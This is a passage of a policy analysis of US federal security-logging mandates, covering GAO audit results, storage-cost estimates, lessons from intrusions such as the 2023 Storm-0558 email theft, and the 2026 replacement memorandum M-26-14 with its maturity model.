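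In its self-assessment, OPM set a goal of level 5, the highest, for incident detection and analysis, but the auditors rated it at level 2. They did not have time to verify the reliability of all the computer-generated data that OPM supplied, and one agency's results cannot be generalized to the other 18. Still, the audit identifies what was missing, which GAO's tracker does not.

OMB's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2024) was more positive. It stated, without giving figures, that agencies had become better at capturing, analysing or storing logs and that the quality of the logs had improved. It also reported that 12 agencies had scored above 90 out of 100 on OMB's cybersecurity metrics, up from one the year before. Only three agencies were at EL3 in GAO's count, which was dated about a month before that fiscal year ended. The two results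 are compatible because OMB's score combines many measures, including the software that watches individual computers, so an agency could score well overall with its logging unfinished.

The same applies to a figure in OMB's *2024 Impact Report* (December 2024), which states that 52 percent of the large agencies had achieved more than 90 percent of the milestones under Executive Order 14028. Logging was only one part of that order, so an agency that had done everything else could be above 90 percent and still be at EL0.

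### Money, staff and old systems

The agencies' most common explanation was a lack of money or capacity. GAO reported that officials at 17 agencies cited funding problems or limited resources, and that 17 agencies said they needed more storage. These two groups may differ from each other and from the 17 agencies at EL0. Twelve agencies cited gaps in their technology or the complexity of their existing systems, some of which were old.

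Eight of the 23 agencies named staffing as an obstacle to logging. The audit also gives a larger figure, 16 of 24, but that covers incident response in general and includes the Defense Department. Those agencies wanted threat analysts, forensic analysts and teams to hunt for intruders, and six agencies had unfilled posts in their SOCs. One official expected to need a team three times as large to store and analyse the additional data. An official at another agency estimated that meeting the tiers would take more than nine years, which would be about 2032 counting from the audit, unless the agency got enough money to hire contractors.

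CISA offered free help, but much of it was for investigating incidents, which does not give an agency the permanent staff to run a logging system. Its incident response team assisted 14 agencies in fiscal year 2021 and 11 in fiscal year 2022, mainly by sending investigators. CISA also held workshops on the logging rules in September 2021 and December 2022. At the time of the second workshop, it published guidance to help agencies decide which logs to deploy, collect and store first. This was more than three months after the EL1 deadline and less than three months before the EL2 deadline.

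Officials told GAO that the two-year timetable had made it hard to secure money for staff, licences and tools. The federal budget calendar is consistent with their account. Agencies had to send OMB their cost estimates by 26 October 2021, when fiscal year 2022 had already begun. Fiscal year 2023 began on 1 October 2022, five weeks after the EL1 deadline, and fiscal year 2024 began five weeks after the EL3 deadline. An agency that relied on the ordinary budget process would have had no new money before the first deadline, and new money from only one annual budget before the last.

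Congress also provided other money. In March 2021, before the executive order, it put $1 billion into the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for agencies' technology projects. According to OMB, the fund made 38 investments worth about $700 million from 2021 to 2023. Those projects ranged well beyond security, and the yearly totals do not list logging separately. Congress also gave CISA $650 million for cybersecurity, and CISA used $257 million of it to help agencies monitor their networks and protect individual devices. The tools for this work produce some of the logs that M-21-31 required, but funding them does not cover the cost of storing logs for years.

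In a comment that OMB published, the Department of Education's chief information security officer, Steven Hernandez, said the fund had allowed advances in a few years that would otherwise have taken a decade. Yet the department told GAO that funding, storage and bandwidth were obstacles to better logging.

GAO gave no dollar figure for the cost of M-21-31, either for the whole government or for any one agency. Budget figures for civilian cybersecurity are too broad to show what the mandate cost or whether it was worth it. The President's budget for fiscal year 2023 included about $10.9 billion, 11 percent more than the year before, for everything from staff to encryption. OMB put the amount at $9.9 billion in fiscal year 2022 and nearly $13 billion in the proposal for fiscal year 2025. It called this a 16 percent increase over two years, though the two amounts are three budget years apart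 and differ by about 30 percent.

### The cost of keeping 70 terabytes a day

One agency's data does allow a rough calculation. An official told GAO that his agency collected just over 7 terabytes of logs a day and kept them for a year. To comply with the requirements, it would have to collect 70 terabytes a day. (A terabyte is a trillion bytes, and a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes.)

At 7 terabytes a day, a year of logs takes up 2,555 terabytes, or about 2.6 petabytes. At 70 terabytes a day, the required 12 months of active storage would take up 25,550 terabytes and the 18 months of cold storage about 38,325, for a total of roughly 64 petabytes. The agency would have to store 25 times as much as before, because it would collect ten times as much each day and keep it two and a half times as long.

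If active storage costs *a* dollars per terabyte per month and cold storage costs *c* dollars, the yearly bill when the storage is full is 12 × (25,550*a* + 38,325*c*). The table uses illustrative prices of $20 for active storage and $4 for cold. These are round numbers, not a supplier's quotation, so an agency would need to substitute the prices in its contract to estimate its own bill.

| Logs collected per day | Time kept | Amount stored | Yearly storage cost at the assumed prices |
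|---|---|---|---|
| 7 terabytes | 12 months active | 2.6 petabytes | $0.6 million |
| 7 terabytes | 12 months active, 18 months cold | 6.4 petabytes | $0.8 million |
| 70 terabytes | 12 months active | 25.6 petabytes | $6.1 million |
| 70 terabytes | 12 months active, 18 months cold | 63.9 petabytes | $8.0 million |

On these assumptions, the cost depends far more on how much data an agency collects than on how long it keeps it. Adding 18 months of cold storage raises the cost by 30 percent, while collecting ten times as much data multiplies it by ten. A drafter who wants to make such a rule cheaper should therefore look at the list of required logs before the retention period. This conclusion depends on cold storage being much cheaper than active storage. If the agency paid the active price throughout, the longer retention would multiply the cost by two and a half.

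An agency that rented storage by the month would also reach the full cost gradually. If it began with empty storage, it would fill the active part after a year and the cold part after 30 months. It would pay about $3.1 million in the first year. An agency that ran its own data centre would have to buy much of the equipment in advance, which is harder within a fixed annual budget.

The estimate could be too high, because logs usually compress well and GAO did not specify whether the 70 terabytes was the size before or after compression. It could also be too low, because M-21-31 required agencies to copy their log files to a backup, which could double the storage for some of them. Some suppliers also charge for retrieving data from cold storage, so a large investigation could add to the cost.

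Storage may be the smaller part of the cost. SIEM suppliers often charge by the amount of data that enters the software. At 70 terabytes a day, a price of $1 per gigabyte comes to $25.6 million a year, compared with $2.6 million at 7 terabytes. Above about 31 cents per gigabyte, the licence would cost more than all the storage in the table's last row. An agency could save money by sending only its most useful logs to the SIEM and keeping the others in plain storage, but M-21-31 had made forwarding to a SIEM part of EL1. Some suppliers charge by the number of users or machines instead, so an agency using one of them might see a much smaller increase.

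The volume also matters for staffing. Another official told GAO that his agency collected over 13 billion log entries a day, or almost 15 terabytes, which is a little over 1,100 bytes per entry. If the first agency's entries were of similar size, its 70 terabytes a day would hold about 60 billion entries, or 700,000 a second. At that volume, people can read only the entries that software selects, and somebody has to write and maintain the selection rules. This makes the estimate of a team three times as large less surprising.

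If all 23 agencies had the $8 million storage bill, together they would pay about $183 million a year, less than 2 percent of the $10.9 billion in the 2023 budget for civilian cybersecurity. The actual total could be lower, since the agency with 70 terabytes may well be one of the larger ones. This suggests that the government as a whole could afford the storage alone. The larger difficulties were probably licences, staff, old systems, and the need for each agency to find the money in a budget already committed to other things.

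### GAO's case for the tiers and the agencies' reply

GAO heard the agencies' explanations and still concluded that it was essential for them to meet the tiers. It argued that without full implementation, agencies ran a greater risk of lacking the information they would need to detect and investigate an attack. The dispute was over how quickly agencies could comply and how much it would cost, and none openly disagreed with the recommendations. Of the 19 agencies that received a logging recommendation, 16 accepted it, and Housing and Urban Development, State and the Treasury took no position.

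GAO's argument is strong for the logs at criticality level 0. SolarWinds had shown what happens when investigators lack records of logins and mailboxes, and 17 agencies had not fully met the requirements for this kind of log. The argument is weaker for the tiers as a whole, because the auditors measured compliance but did not examine whether agencies at EL3 found intruders sooner than agencies at EL0. They also had no cost figures to weigh against the benefit. EL3 included logging changes to a spam dictionary, and it is hard to see why that is as essential as recording who logged in. Health and Human Services was in effect asking for a shorter list when it asked which logs CISA considered critical to incident response.

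The agencies' case rests mostly on statements by their own officials, who have an obvious reason to blame the budget for a missed deadline. The timing of the first deadline supports this explanation, but it becomes less convincing with each year that followed. By May 2026, four more fiscal years had begun since the EL1 deadline, so lack of time cannot explain why 19 agencies still could not satisfy the auditors. Either the agencies never received the money, or they spent it on other work, or they did more than they could prove.

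Weak enforcement probably contributed. M-21-31 carried no penalty, so an agency could save millions of dollars by missing a deadline and face only criticism in an audit. More than 75 percent of federal civilian agencies also missed a CISA deadline for securing their cloud services, according to *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026). Homeland Security's inspector general found that CISA had no power to enforce its directives, even though the law requires agencies to comply.

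OMB was better placed than CISA to deal with the problem because it helps write the President's budget as well as the rules. An OMB official told GAO that the office had consulted private companies about costs and helped agencies budget for logging, but 17 agency officials still reported a shortage of money or other resources. OMB eventually conceded part of the agencies' case in M-26-14, describing some of the old requirements as "neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies", Federal News Network reported.

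## What logs revealed and missed in later intrusions

GAO's audit measured agencies' compliance with M-21-31, but an agency can keep many logs and still miss an intruder. Evidence on detection comes mostly from investigations of single incidents. The most detailed is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a joint government and industry body established in 2022, examined the theft of government email from Microsoft's cloud in May and June 2023.

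The attackers belonged to a group Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which several of the Board's sources linked to the Chinese government. They got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and the personal accounts of 503 people. Their victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

When a user logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a piece of data that the mail servers accept as proof of identity, and signs it with a secret key. The attackers had obtained one of these signing keys, so they could make their own tokens without needing anyone's password. The key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software caused the mail servers to accept it for business and government accounts too.

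### How the State Department noticed

On 15 June 2023 the State Department's security operations center saw anomalies in access to the department's mail systems. The next day it received several alerts from "Big Yellow Taxi", a rule its staff had written. The rule searched the MailItemsAccessed log, which tracks access to mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. State had used that log to list the applications that normally opened its mailboxes and how each one behaved, and its rules flagged departures from that pattern. A rule that looked only for failed logins would probably have found nothing, because the forged tokens passed as valid.

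The alerts did not look especially serious, because the activity could have been normal and the rule had raised false alarms before. State graded the event as moderate, but it investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft the same day. By 19 June, it had established that the attackers had accessed six accounts. It later found seven more, one of them by analysing a server that the attackers had rented.

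The State Department told the FBI that the access to its mailboxes had begun on 13 June. If so, its security operations center noticed within about two days. Stopping the attackers took longer. Microsoft at first assumed they had stolen credentials or compromised a device, and did not invalidate the signing key until 24 June.

State was still at EL0 two months later. But it had one very useful log, and its analysts, who had three years' experience of strange mailbox access, knew what to look for in it. The Board heard that few organisations analysed this log in detail because it is so large, and that smaller ones would find this analysis difficult.

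CISA later imitated the attackers' email downloads using its own tokens and concluded that the attackers could not have avoided leaving entries in the MailItemsAccessed log. Any customer who had that log therefore had evidence of the theft.

### Records that came with a premium licence

State had the log because it had bought Microsoft's G5 licence for government agencies, which included the auditing product Purview Audit (Premium). Few, if any, of the other victims had done the same.

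The Department of Commerce did not have the licence for premium logging, and it learned of the intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft first dated the data theft to 21 June, but audit logs it supplied later showed access from 6 June, 17 days before Commerce was notified. Microsoft then turned on premium logging for Commerce, but this recorded only new events because Microsoft had not collected the earlier entries for customers without the licence. Microsoft also gave Commerce parts of the ordinary audit logs and some network addresses to search for, but the department could not fully assess what had happened.

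Investigators in Britain had the same difficulty. The victims there had no enhanced logs, so the National Cyber Security Centre could not easily check what Microsoft told it about earlier activity. On Microsoft's initial advice, the centre wrongly suspected that the attackers were stealing tokens from phones and other devices, and it spent the first two days collecting as many of those devices as it could.

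The Board recommended that cloud providers stop charging extra for detailed security logs. It said customers should by default get a record of all access to their business data, including access by the provider itself, and that the provider should keep this record for at least six months at no charge.

Microsoft had by then agreed to much of this. In July 2023, in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*, it promised customers on the standard plan detailed logs of email access and more than 30 other types of log. It also doubled the default retention period to 180 days. CISA's director, Jen Easterly, said her agency had been working with the company on this for over a year, so the discussions had started well before the intrusion, though the intrusion may have led to the agreement.

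The expanded logs reached standard customers slowly. Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Purview Audit Standard Perks May Not Arrive Until 2024* (2023) quoted a security architect, Nathan McNulty, who had noticed that these customers would not get MailItemsAccessed until September 2024. After a six-month pilot, CISA announced in early 2024 that all federal agencies using Purview Audit would get the expanded logs whatever their licence, and that Microsoft would turn them on automatically. The following year CISA published a playbook explaining how to use each new log to hunt for intruders.

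CISA also said that the new data would help more agencies meet M-21-31, which suggests that some had been unable to meet part of the mandate without paying for a better licence. All three deadlines had passed by then. Agencies that relied on Microsoft's 180 days of storage still had to copy the free logs somewhere else, because M-21-31 required 12 months of active storage.

### How the attackers got the signing key

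Nobody has established publicly how the key was stolen, partly because logs had expired. In *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (September 2023), Microsoft proposed that a signing system crashed in April 2021 and left a memory snapshot that wrongly contained the key, that staff moved the snapshot to a less protected network for debugging, and that the attackers reached it there through an engineer's account. Microsoft called this the most probable route, but said that "due to log retention policies" it had no logs with specific evidence of the theft.

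Microsoft later corrected much of this account. It told the Board in November 2023 that it had found no snapshot containing the key, and it corrected the post in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Its leading hypothesis is still that operational errors let the key leave the secure environment and that the attackers then reached it through the engineer's account. But the Board found that Microsoft did not know how or when the key was stolen. The company had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including that an insider stole the key as it was being created, and was still investigating them nine months after the discovery.

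Longer retention might not have solved the case. Microsoft blamed its retention policies for the lack of evidence about one particular route, but that route may be the wrong one, and it is unclear whether the deleted logs would have recorded someone copying the key. The attackers were in Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021. Under the retention periods in M-21-31, 12 months of logs would have reached back from June 2023 only to June 2022, while 30 months would have reached back to December 2020 and covered the whole of that earlier intrusion. If the theft happened before December 2020, 30 months would not have been enough either.

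The start of the email theft is uncertain for a similar reason. Microsoft gave it as 15 May 2023, but the Board heard that the theft might have begun earlier, because Microsoft's date reflected a standard 30-day retention period. Thirty days before State's report to Microsoft is 17 May. Investigators should be suspicious of an apparent start date so close to that of the oldest surviving records.

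For keys like this one, the Board proposed that providers log all access to the keys and the systems that hold them, and analyse those logs continuously. Providers would keep the logs for as long as the key is in use and for at least two years after it expires, with ten years or more for some types of log. For the 2016 key, this would have meant keeping the first entries until at least June 2025. M-21-31's 30-month retention period ran from each event, regardless of how long the protected asset remained valuable. The Board's approach seems better suited to any secret that someone can copy without disturbing the original, including model weights.

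Microsoft did have logs of how the attackers used the key, and these became much more informative after it revoked the key. No legitimate system was still signing with it, so every further use was malicious, which helped Microsoft identify the victims. The Board thought Microsoft could probably have caught the intrusion itself if it had set up alerts for tokens its own systems would not have produced. One way is to record every token issued and check each incoming token against that record. State's analysts had to judge whether unusual activity was innocent, but a token missing from such a record would have been much harder to explain as innocent.

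### The alert of 15 July 2024

The following year, a large federal civilian agency had a useful alert, but nobody looked at it. CISA's 2025 advisory *CISA Shares Lessons Learned from an Incident Response Engagement* describes the case without naming the victim.

Attackers entered on 11 July 2024 through a public-facing server that ran GeoServer, a program for publishing map data. The flaw they used had been public for 11 days. On 15 July the agency's endpoint detection software raised an alert about one of their tools on that server. The agency did not continuously review such alerts, and it missed this one. On 24 July the attackers entered a second server through the same flaw. The agency's security operations center noticed the intrusion on 31 July, when the software raised several alerts about a database server, and isolated that server.

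The intrusion had lasted 20 days. If someone had read the first alert when it appeared, the agency could have started its response four days into the intrusion, nine days before the attackers entered the second server.

The agency then called in CISA. Investigators found in web logs that the address the attackers used to break in had earlier scanned the server for weaknesses, and they found in endpoint logs that the attackers had explored the internal network. But a web server that the attackers passed through had no endpoint protection, and CISA could not determine how they had gained higher privileges.

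CISA's investigators could not at first review everything in the agency's SIEM because the agency could not give them remote access. They also had to wait for an internal board to approve installing their monitoring software. M-21-31 had required agencies to provide logs to CISA on request, and the deadline had passed almost two years before. But the agency's incident response plan had no procedure for bringing in outsiders, and the agency had not tested the plan for a long time. A rule that requires agencies to share logs would work better if it also required them to hand some over periodically as an exercise.

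### When Microsoft lost its customers' logs

An organisation can also lose logs without an intruder. At 23:00 UTC on 2 September 2024, some of the programs that upload log data inside Microsoft's cloud began to malfunction. The cause was a bug that appeared when Microsoft released a fix for a different problem, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*. Microsoft detected the failure on 5 September and two weeks later introduced a partial workaround, periodically restarting the affected programs or servers. For some services the malfunction lasted until 3 October, according to a report reposted by CISO2CISO.

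Some of the data was permanently lost. The affected records included sign-in logs from Entra, Microsoft's identity service, and security alerts in Sentinel, its SIEM. John Sheehan, a Microsoft vice president, told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had fixed the problem by rolling back a change and had notified every affected customer.

Microsoft said that the failure was unrelated to any security compromise, and no intrusion is known to have occurred during it. But an investigator who finds no suspicious logins in those weeks cannot tell whether there were none or whether the entries are missing. An agency that forwarded its cloud logs to central storage, as M-21-31 required, would have had the same gap, because the entries were lost before it could copy them.

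M-21-31 required an alert if logging stopped unexpectedly. Here the logging only became incomplete, so a customer who checked that entries were still arriving might have seen nothing wrong. A stricter rule could require agencies to compare the number of entries with the usual volume, or require providers to number entries in sequence so that gaps are visible.

### Old email logs at the bank regulator

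The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, had plenty of logs when it discovered an intrusion in 2025. On 11 February it learned that an administrative account was interacting unusually with staff mailboxes, as the OCC (2025) told Congress in April. Investigators then analysed all the bureau's email logs since 2022, according to the OCC's first announcement.

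The OCC did not say in that announcement when the attackers got in. Tech Monitor reported that, according to Bloomberg's sources, they entered in June 2023 and accessed more than 150,000 emails. If that date is right, they were inside for about 20 months, and the surviving logs covered the whole period. Twelve months of logs would have missed roughly the first eight months.

Long retention therefore probably helped the OCC measure the damage, but it did not lead to earlier discovery. The acting comptroller, Rodney Hood, spoke of "long-held organisational and structural deficiencies" and promised accountability for any missed internal findings, according to National Technology News' *Critical security breach at US banking regulator exposes sensitive data*. His statement suggests that someone had a warning and did not act on it, but does not specify whether the warning was a security alert,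 an audit finding or something else.

The logs also could not show how serious the theft was. In February the OCC reported that a limited number of accounts were affected. It declared a major incident only after internal and outside reviewers had examined the emails and attachments.

CISA had a better experience with its own logs in 2026, although the incident was a leak rather than a proven intrusion. A contractor had put dozens of the agency's credentials, including administrative keys to its cloud servers, in a public code repository. They stayed there for almost six months, and CISA learned of the leak on 15 May 2026 from a reporter, who had heard about it from a security researcher. The researcher told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that nine automated warnings about the leak had gone unanswered.

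In its account of the incident that July, CISA reported that it had determined from its logs that nobody had used the credentials outside its own environments and that no customer or mission data was exposed. CISA was assessing itself, and it also found places where it needed more logging. But without the logs, it would have had to treat six months of possible access as actual access.

### Whether more logs mean more detection

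These cases cannot show how common each failure is, because they include only incidents that someone discovered and wrote up. CISA's red teams, which test an organisation's defences by attacking it with its permission, provide a check because they know exactly when they entered and what they did.

In a 2023 test of a federal civilian agency, the testers took full control of the agency's Windows network and remained undetected throughout the first phase (CISA, 2024). CISA's advisory criticised how the agency collected, kept and analysed its logs. In this case, poor logging and a failure to detect the intrusion occurred together, as the mandate's supporters would expect.

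In a more recent pair of tests that came closer to an experiment, CISA attacked two critical infrastructure organisations at the same time with nearly identical methods, according to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026). The SOC at one, a water utility, isolated the affected machines within minutes. The other organisation received alerts but largely let the attack continue, according to eWEEK's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), and learned of the breach only when CISA told it afterwards. Both had software that could raise an alert, so the difference lay largely in how their staff responded. Even the utility eventually lost control of its network, and two organisations are too few to support a general rule.

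A lack of logs can also make an organisation look safer than it is. CISA (2025) and the Coast Guard searched another infrastructure operator's network and found no sign of an intruder, but they also found insufficient logging, which makes the lack of signs less reassuring.

Like GAO's audit, the Board's review and CISA's advisories do not measure the effect of M-21-31 on detection. To measure it, a researcher would need the dates of entry and discovery for many intrusions, and each agency's logging tier at the time. Because so few agencies were above EL0, even complete data might not have given a clear answer.

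The cases support a weaker version of the mandate's premise. Commerce could not have detected the email theft the way State did, because it lacked the log. But the agency in CISA's 2025 advisory had the alert it needed, and the OCC had years of email logs. Continuous review might have helped both agencies more than additional types of log.

The table gives a case for each way logging failed. No intruder in these cases is known to have altered the logs, but investigators are less likely to notice a successful alteration than any other logging failure.

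| How logging failed | Case | Entry and discovery | What happened to the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not recorded | Commerce Department email, 2023 | Access from 6 June, notified by Microsoft on 23 June | Without the premium licence, Microsoft never collected the detailed mailbox log |
| Not kept | Microsoft's signing key | Date of theft unknown, misuse of the key discovered on 26 June 2023 | Microsoft cited its retention policies for the lack of logs on the route it thought most likely |
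| Not read | Unnamed federal agency, 2024 | Entry on 11 July, discovery on 31 July | Nobody saw the alert of 15 July |
| Not read in time, apparently | OCC email, 2023 to 2025 | Entry reportedly in June 2023, discovery on 11 February 2025 | Email logs went back to 2022, but they served mainly to measure the damage |
| Lost | Microsoft's customer logs, 2024 | No known intrusion. The failure began on 2 September and Microsoft detected it on 5 September | Some sign-in records and security alerts were unrecoverable |
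| Altered | No confirmed case | Not applicable | Not applicable |

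## The 2026 replacement and how it scores each system

M-26-14 lets agencies keep logs for a shorter time and puts more weight on alerts. Vought justified the change by saying that agencies had to notice attackers sooner, because attackers were using automation and AI to break in faster and move between systems. He added that M-21-31 had improved agencies' basic capabilities but had also made them store vast amounts of data "without clear utility".

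Vought did not name that data, but full packet captures are a likely example because agencies had to keep them for only 72 hours. Agencies were unlikely to discover a breach that quickly, so the captures did not always justify their cost, according to Nextgov's *CISA Tells Agencies What to Prioritize to Meet Cybersecurity Log Mandate* (2023). M-26-14 does not mention packet captures.

The new memorandum sets two objectives. Continuous event monitoring (CEM) means watching logs in real time to flag and respond to suspicious activity. Threat hunting, investigation, response and forensics (THIRF) means using logs to find hidden intruders and reconstruct what they did. The State Department's "Big Yellow Taxi" rule was an example of CEM, while the OCC was doing THIRF when it searched its email logs back to 2022.

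Both objectives apply to every information system that an agency or its contractors operate, apart from the exempt national security, defence and intelligence systems. M-26-14 explicitly includes operational technology, such as building or dam controls, and internet-connected devices, such as cameras and sensors.

### Six months searchable, one year retrievable

Agencies must keep logs searchable for at least six months after creation and retrievable for at least a year. Searchable logs are ready for immediate use, so detection rules can run on them directly. Retrievable logs need at least one step first, such as moving them out of an archive. Vought set no limit on how long that step may take.

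The agency that would have needed about 64 petabytes of storage under M-21-31 would need about 26 for a year of logs at the same daily volume. If it kept six months in active storage and six in cold, its yearly storage bill would fall from $8.0 million to about $3.7 million at the prices assumed for that estimate.

It may not be able to save that much. M-26-14 warns agencies that they must still follow government-wide records schedules, and NARA's 2022 schedule set a 30-month retention period for event logs. OMB's strict 30-month rule is gone, as Splunk, which sells SIEM software, tells its customers, but an agency that wants to delete its logs after a year should first check that NARA allows it. If it has to keep them for the full 30 months and moves them to cold storage after six, the bill comes to about $5.5 million.

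The shorter period also preserves less evidence, and a year of logs would probably not have covered the whole OCC intrusion. OMB left it to CISA to recommend where agencies should exceed the minimum.

### Eleven activities in place of a list

M-26-14 replaces M-21-31's long list of log types with eleven activities that an agency's logs must support. The agency works out which logs it needs. The examples in the table again use Dana Lee, the invented administrator who copied a sensitive file from cloud storage.

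| What the logs must support | What that would mean in Lee's case |
|---|---|
| Determining the identity behind an operation | Which account copied the file |
| Determining network addresses, protocols, ports and session details | Where the request came from and where the file went |
| Identifying the access, modification or destruction of data and other resources | Which file the account opened |
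| Identifying changes to privileges | Whether Lee had just gained access to the folder |
| Identifying changes to equipment on the network | Whether the laptop was new |
| Monitoring warnings from security tools | Whether endpoint software flagged the transfer |
| Looking for known signs of compromise | Whether the address belonged to a known attacker |
| Looking for anomalous behaviour | Whether Lee usually downloaded such files |
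| Determining how much data an incident affected, and of what types | How many files left, and what was in them |
| Determining how an attacker got in and moved around | Whether someone had stolen Lee's password, and how |
| Generating automated alerts for all of the above | Whether the SOC heard about any of it |

The third activity requires agencies to be able to identify access to data, which M-21-31 had left in doubt. An agency that relies on CloudTrail's default settings for Amazon's cloud storage therefore needs another record of who opened each file. The ninth activity is also demanding, and the Commerce Department could not have met it for its email in 2023 because it lacked the premium log.

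An agency may now drop a type of log that contributes to none of these activities. The disadvantage is that it is much harder for an auditor to check whether logs support an activity than to check a list of log types. An agency might learn only during a real investigation that its logs do not support the tenth activity. A simulated attack like those CISA's red teams carry out would test this earlier, but M-26-14 does not require one.

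Agencies can forward all their logs to one place, leave them where they are and give the top-level SOC access, or combine the two, provided that the SOC can readily use the logs. They do not have to use a SIEM, and going without one could save them more money than the shorter retention period if their supplier charges by volume. The top-level SOC also no longer has to wait until the later tiers to see its components' logs.

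| | M-21-31 | M-26-14 |
|---|---|---|
| What to record | 58 rows of log types, ranked by criticality level | Whatever logs support the eleven activities |
| How long to keep it | 12 months active, then 18 months cold, for nearly all logs | Searchable for six months, retrievable until a year after creation |
| Where to keep it | Central collection in each component, with forwarding to a SIEM | Anywhere the top-level SOC can readily use it |
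| Clocks | Precise to the millisecond, set by GPS or an authenticated national time service | Consistently accurate, set by a traceable source the agency chooses |
| Checks against tampering | Hash checks from the first tier | Regular hashing from level 3 |
| Logs for CISA and the FBI | On request, to their timeline | On request after a known or suspected compromise, to their timeline where practicable |
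| What gets a grade | The whole agency | Each system |
| Final deadline | Two years after the memorandum | 320 days after CISA's guidance, about 13 months after the memorandum |
| Penalty | None | None |

M-26-14 dropped some useful rules along with the list. It sets no minimum fields beyond an accurate timestamp and does not repeat the requirement for an alert when logging stops unexpectedly. Agencies also no longer have to send CISA the formats of their own software's logs.

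### How a system gets its level

The new maturity model scores five elements of each system on levels from 0 to 4. An asset here is a piece of hardware or software that belongs to the system.

| Element | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory visibility: share of assets in a central inventory | 70% | 80%, updated daily | 90%, updated daily | 95%, updated daily |
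| Collection coverage: share of inventoried assets with usable logs | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Collection operations: share of the baseline covered by alerts | Under 50% | 50 to 70%, with periodic tuning | At least 70%, with routine tuning | At least 95%, with advanced tuning |
| Data retention | Retrievable for 6 months | Retrievable for 12 months | Searchable for 3 months, retrievable for 12 | Searchable for 6 months, retrievable for 12 |
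| Log management | Stored | Encrypted at rest | Encrypted in transit and at rest, regularly hashed | Encrypted, with temporary access rights, regular reviews and two approvals before disposal |

A system that misses the level 1 requirement for an element is at level 0 for that element. Its overall level is the lowest level it has for any element.

Suppose a benefits system has 1,000 assets. The agency's inventory is updated daily and includes 92 percent of them, and the agency has usable logs for 85 percent of the inventoried assets. Alerts cover 72 percent of the baseline, and staff tune them routinely. The logs are searchable for three months and retrievable for twelve. The agency encrypts them in transit and at rest and hashes them regularly. Four elements reach level 3, but coverage reaches only level 2, so the system is at level 2.

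The agency's inventory holds 920 assets, of which 782 have usable logs. To reach 90 percent it needs 828, so it has to add logging to 46 more.

Coverage counts only assets in the inventory, so the share of all assets with usable logs is the product of the two percentages, which is lower than either one. In the example, 782 of the 1,000 assets have usable logs, or about 78 percent. A system that just meets both thresholds for level 1 may have logs for only 35 percent of its assets (0.7 × 0.5). At level 3 the minimum is 81 percent.

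Counting this way can also penalise an agency for learning more about its network. If staff find 60 of the 80 missing assets and none of them has logging, the inventory rises to 98 percent, but coverage falls to 782 out of 980, or 79.8 percent. The system drops to level 1 even though it records as much as before. An overseer could avoid this by asking for logged assets as a share of all assets, found by any method.

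The score for alerts is also open to interpretation, because M-26-14 does not explain how to calculate a percentage of the baseline. If each of the eleven activities counts equally, alerts for eight of them come to 73 percent, enough for level 3, even if access to data is one of the three without alerts. The model also measures whether alerts exist and whether staff tune them, but not how quickly anyone reads them, so the agency that missed the alert of 15 July 2024 could have scored well on this element.

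### Three months or six

Level 3 of the maturity model requires three months of searchable logs, but the baseline in the same memorandum requires six. The model doesn't require six months until level 4, which has no deadline.

Barmettler (2026), in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*, advises agencies to design for six. Barmettler works for Swish, which sells M-26-14 readiness assessments, but the advice follows from the text, which says logs "must" meet the baseline as a minimum. However, the baseline has no deadline of its own, so an agency could report every system at level 3 by the final deadline with only half the searchable logs the baseline requires, and an overseer who saw only the levels would not know.

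Protection against tampering also comes late. At level 1, agencies only have to store their logs, and they do not have to hash them until level 3.

### Percentages instead of one grade

Agencies now report the percentage of their systems at each level. This means an agency that has nearly finished, like the one stuck at EL0 with 98 percent of its work done, can get credit for its progress.

M-26-14 is less clear about what counts as meeting a deadline. It requires agencies to achieve each level "across all elements of the maturity model" but does not specify what share of their systems must reach it. The natural reading is all of them. An agency with 98 percent of its systems at the required level would then miss the deadline, though its report would show the 98 percent.

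A percentage of systems also gives a small public website the same weight as a database of tax returns. Vought asked CISA to emphasise high value assets and high-impact systems in its guidance, but agencies do not have to report separate figures for them. An agency could therefore raise its percentage fastest by starting with its simplest systems. Reporting high value assets separately would remove that incentive and would take little extra work.

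### CISA's Logging Reference Architecture

CISA published the Logging Reference Architecture (LRA) on 20 August 2026, the deadline set by M-26-14. According to *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture* (Edwards, 2026), CISA developed the guidance with OMB and the council of federal chief information security officers, and issued a template for agencies' plans. The LRA covers identity, endpoints, networks, applications, the cloud, operational technology and connected devices.

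Under the LRA, as Barmettler describes it, agencies should start from the security outcomes they need, then decide what data to collect, how to move and protect it, and how to check that it all works. CISA did not prescribe particular products. The LRA splits THIRF into threat hunting, incident response and digital forensics and gives tests for each. For incident response, the test is whether staff can identify the affected systems, accounts and data and reconstruct a timeline.

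Much of the guidance concerns logs that exist but are no use in an attack. A connected source can still fail investigators if its entries arrive late, lack important details or carry unreliable timestamps (Zorz, 2026, *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*). The LRA therefore includes two checklists, one for the design and one for whether the logging works in practice. The second covers whether the agency can detect that its logging has degraded. This partly restores the alert that M-26-14 left out, and is better suited than the old rule to failures like Microsoft's partial loss of customer logs in 2024.

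CISA also warns against using a SIEM as the main store for all logs, which almost reverses the approach of M-21-31. Such a store becomes expensive and fragile as the volume grows. A SIEM may also reformat or shorten entries as it takes them in, and if no other copy exists, investigators cannot recover what it removed. CISA's preferred design collects logs in whatever way suits each source and then handles them through shared systems. It has separate kinds of storage for searchable logs, retrievable logs, and evidence that nobody may change.

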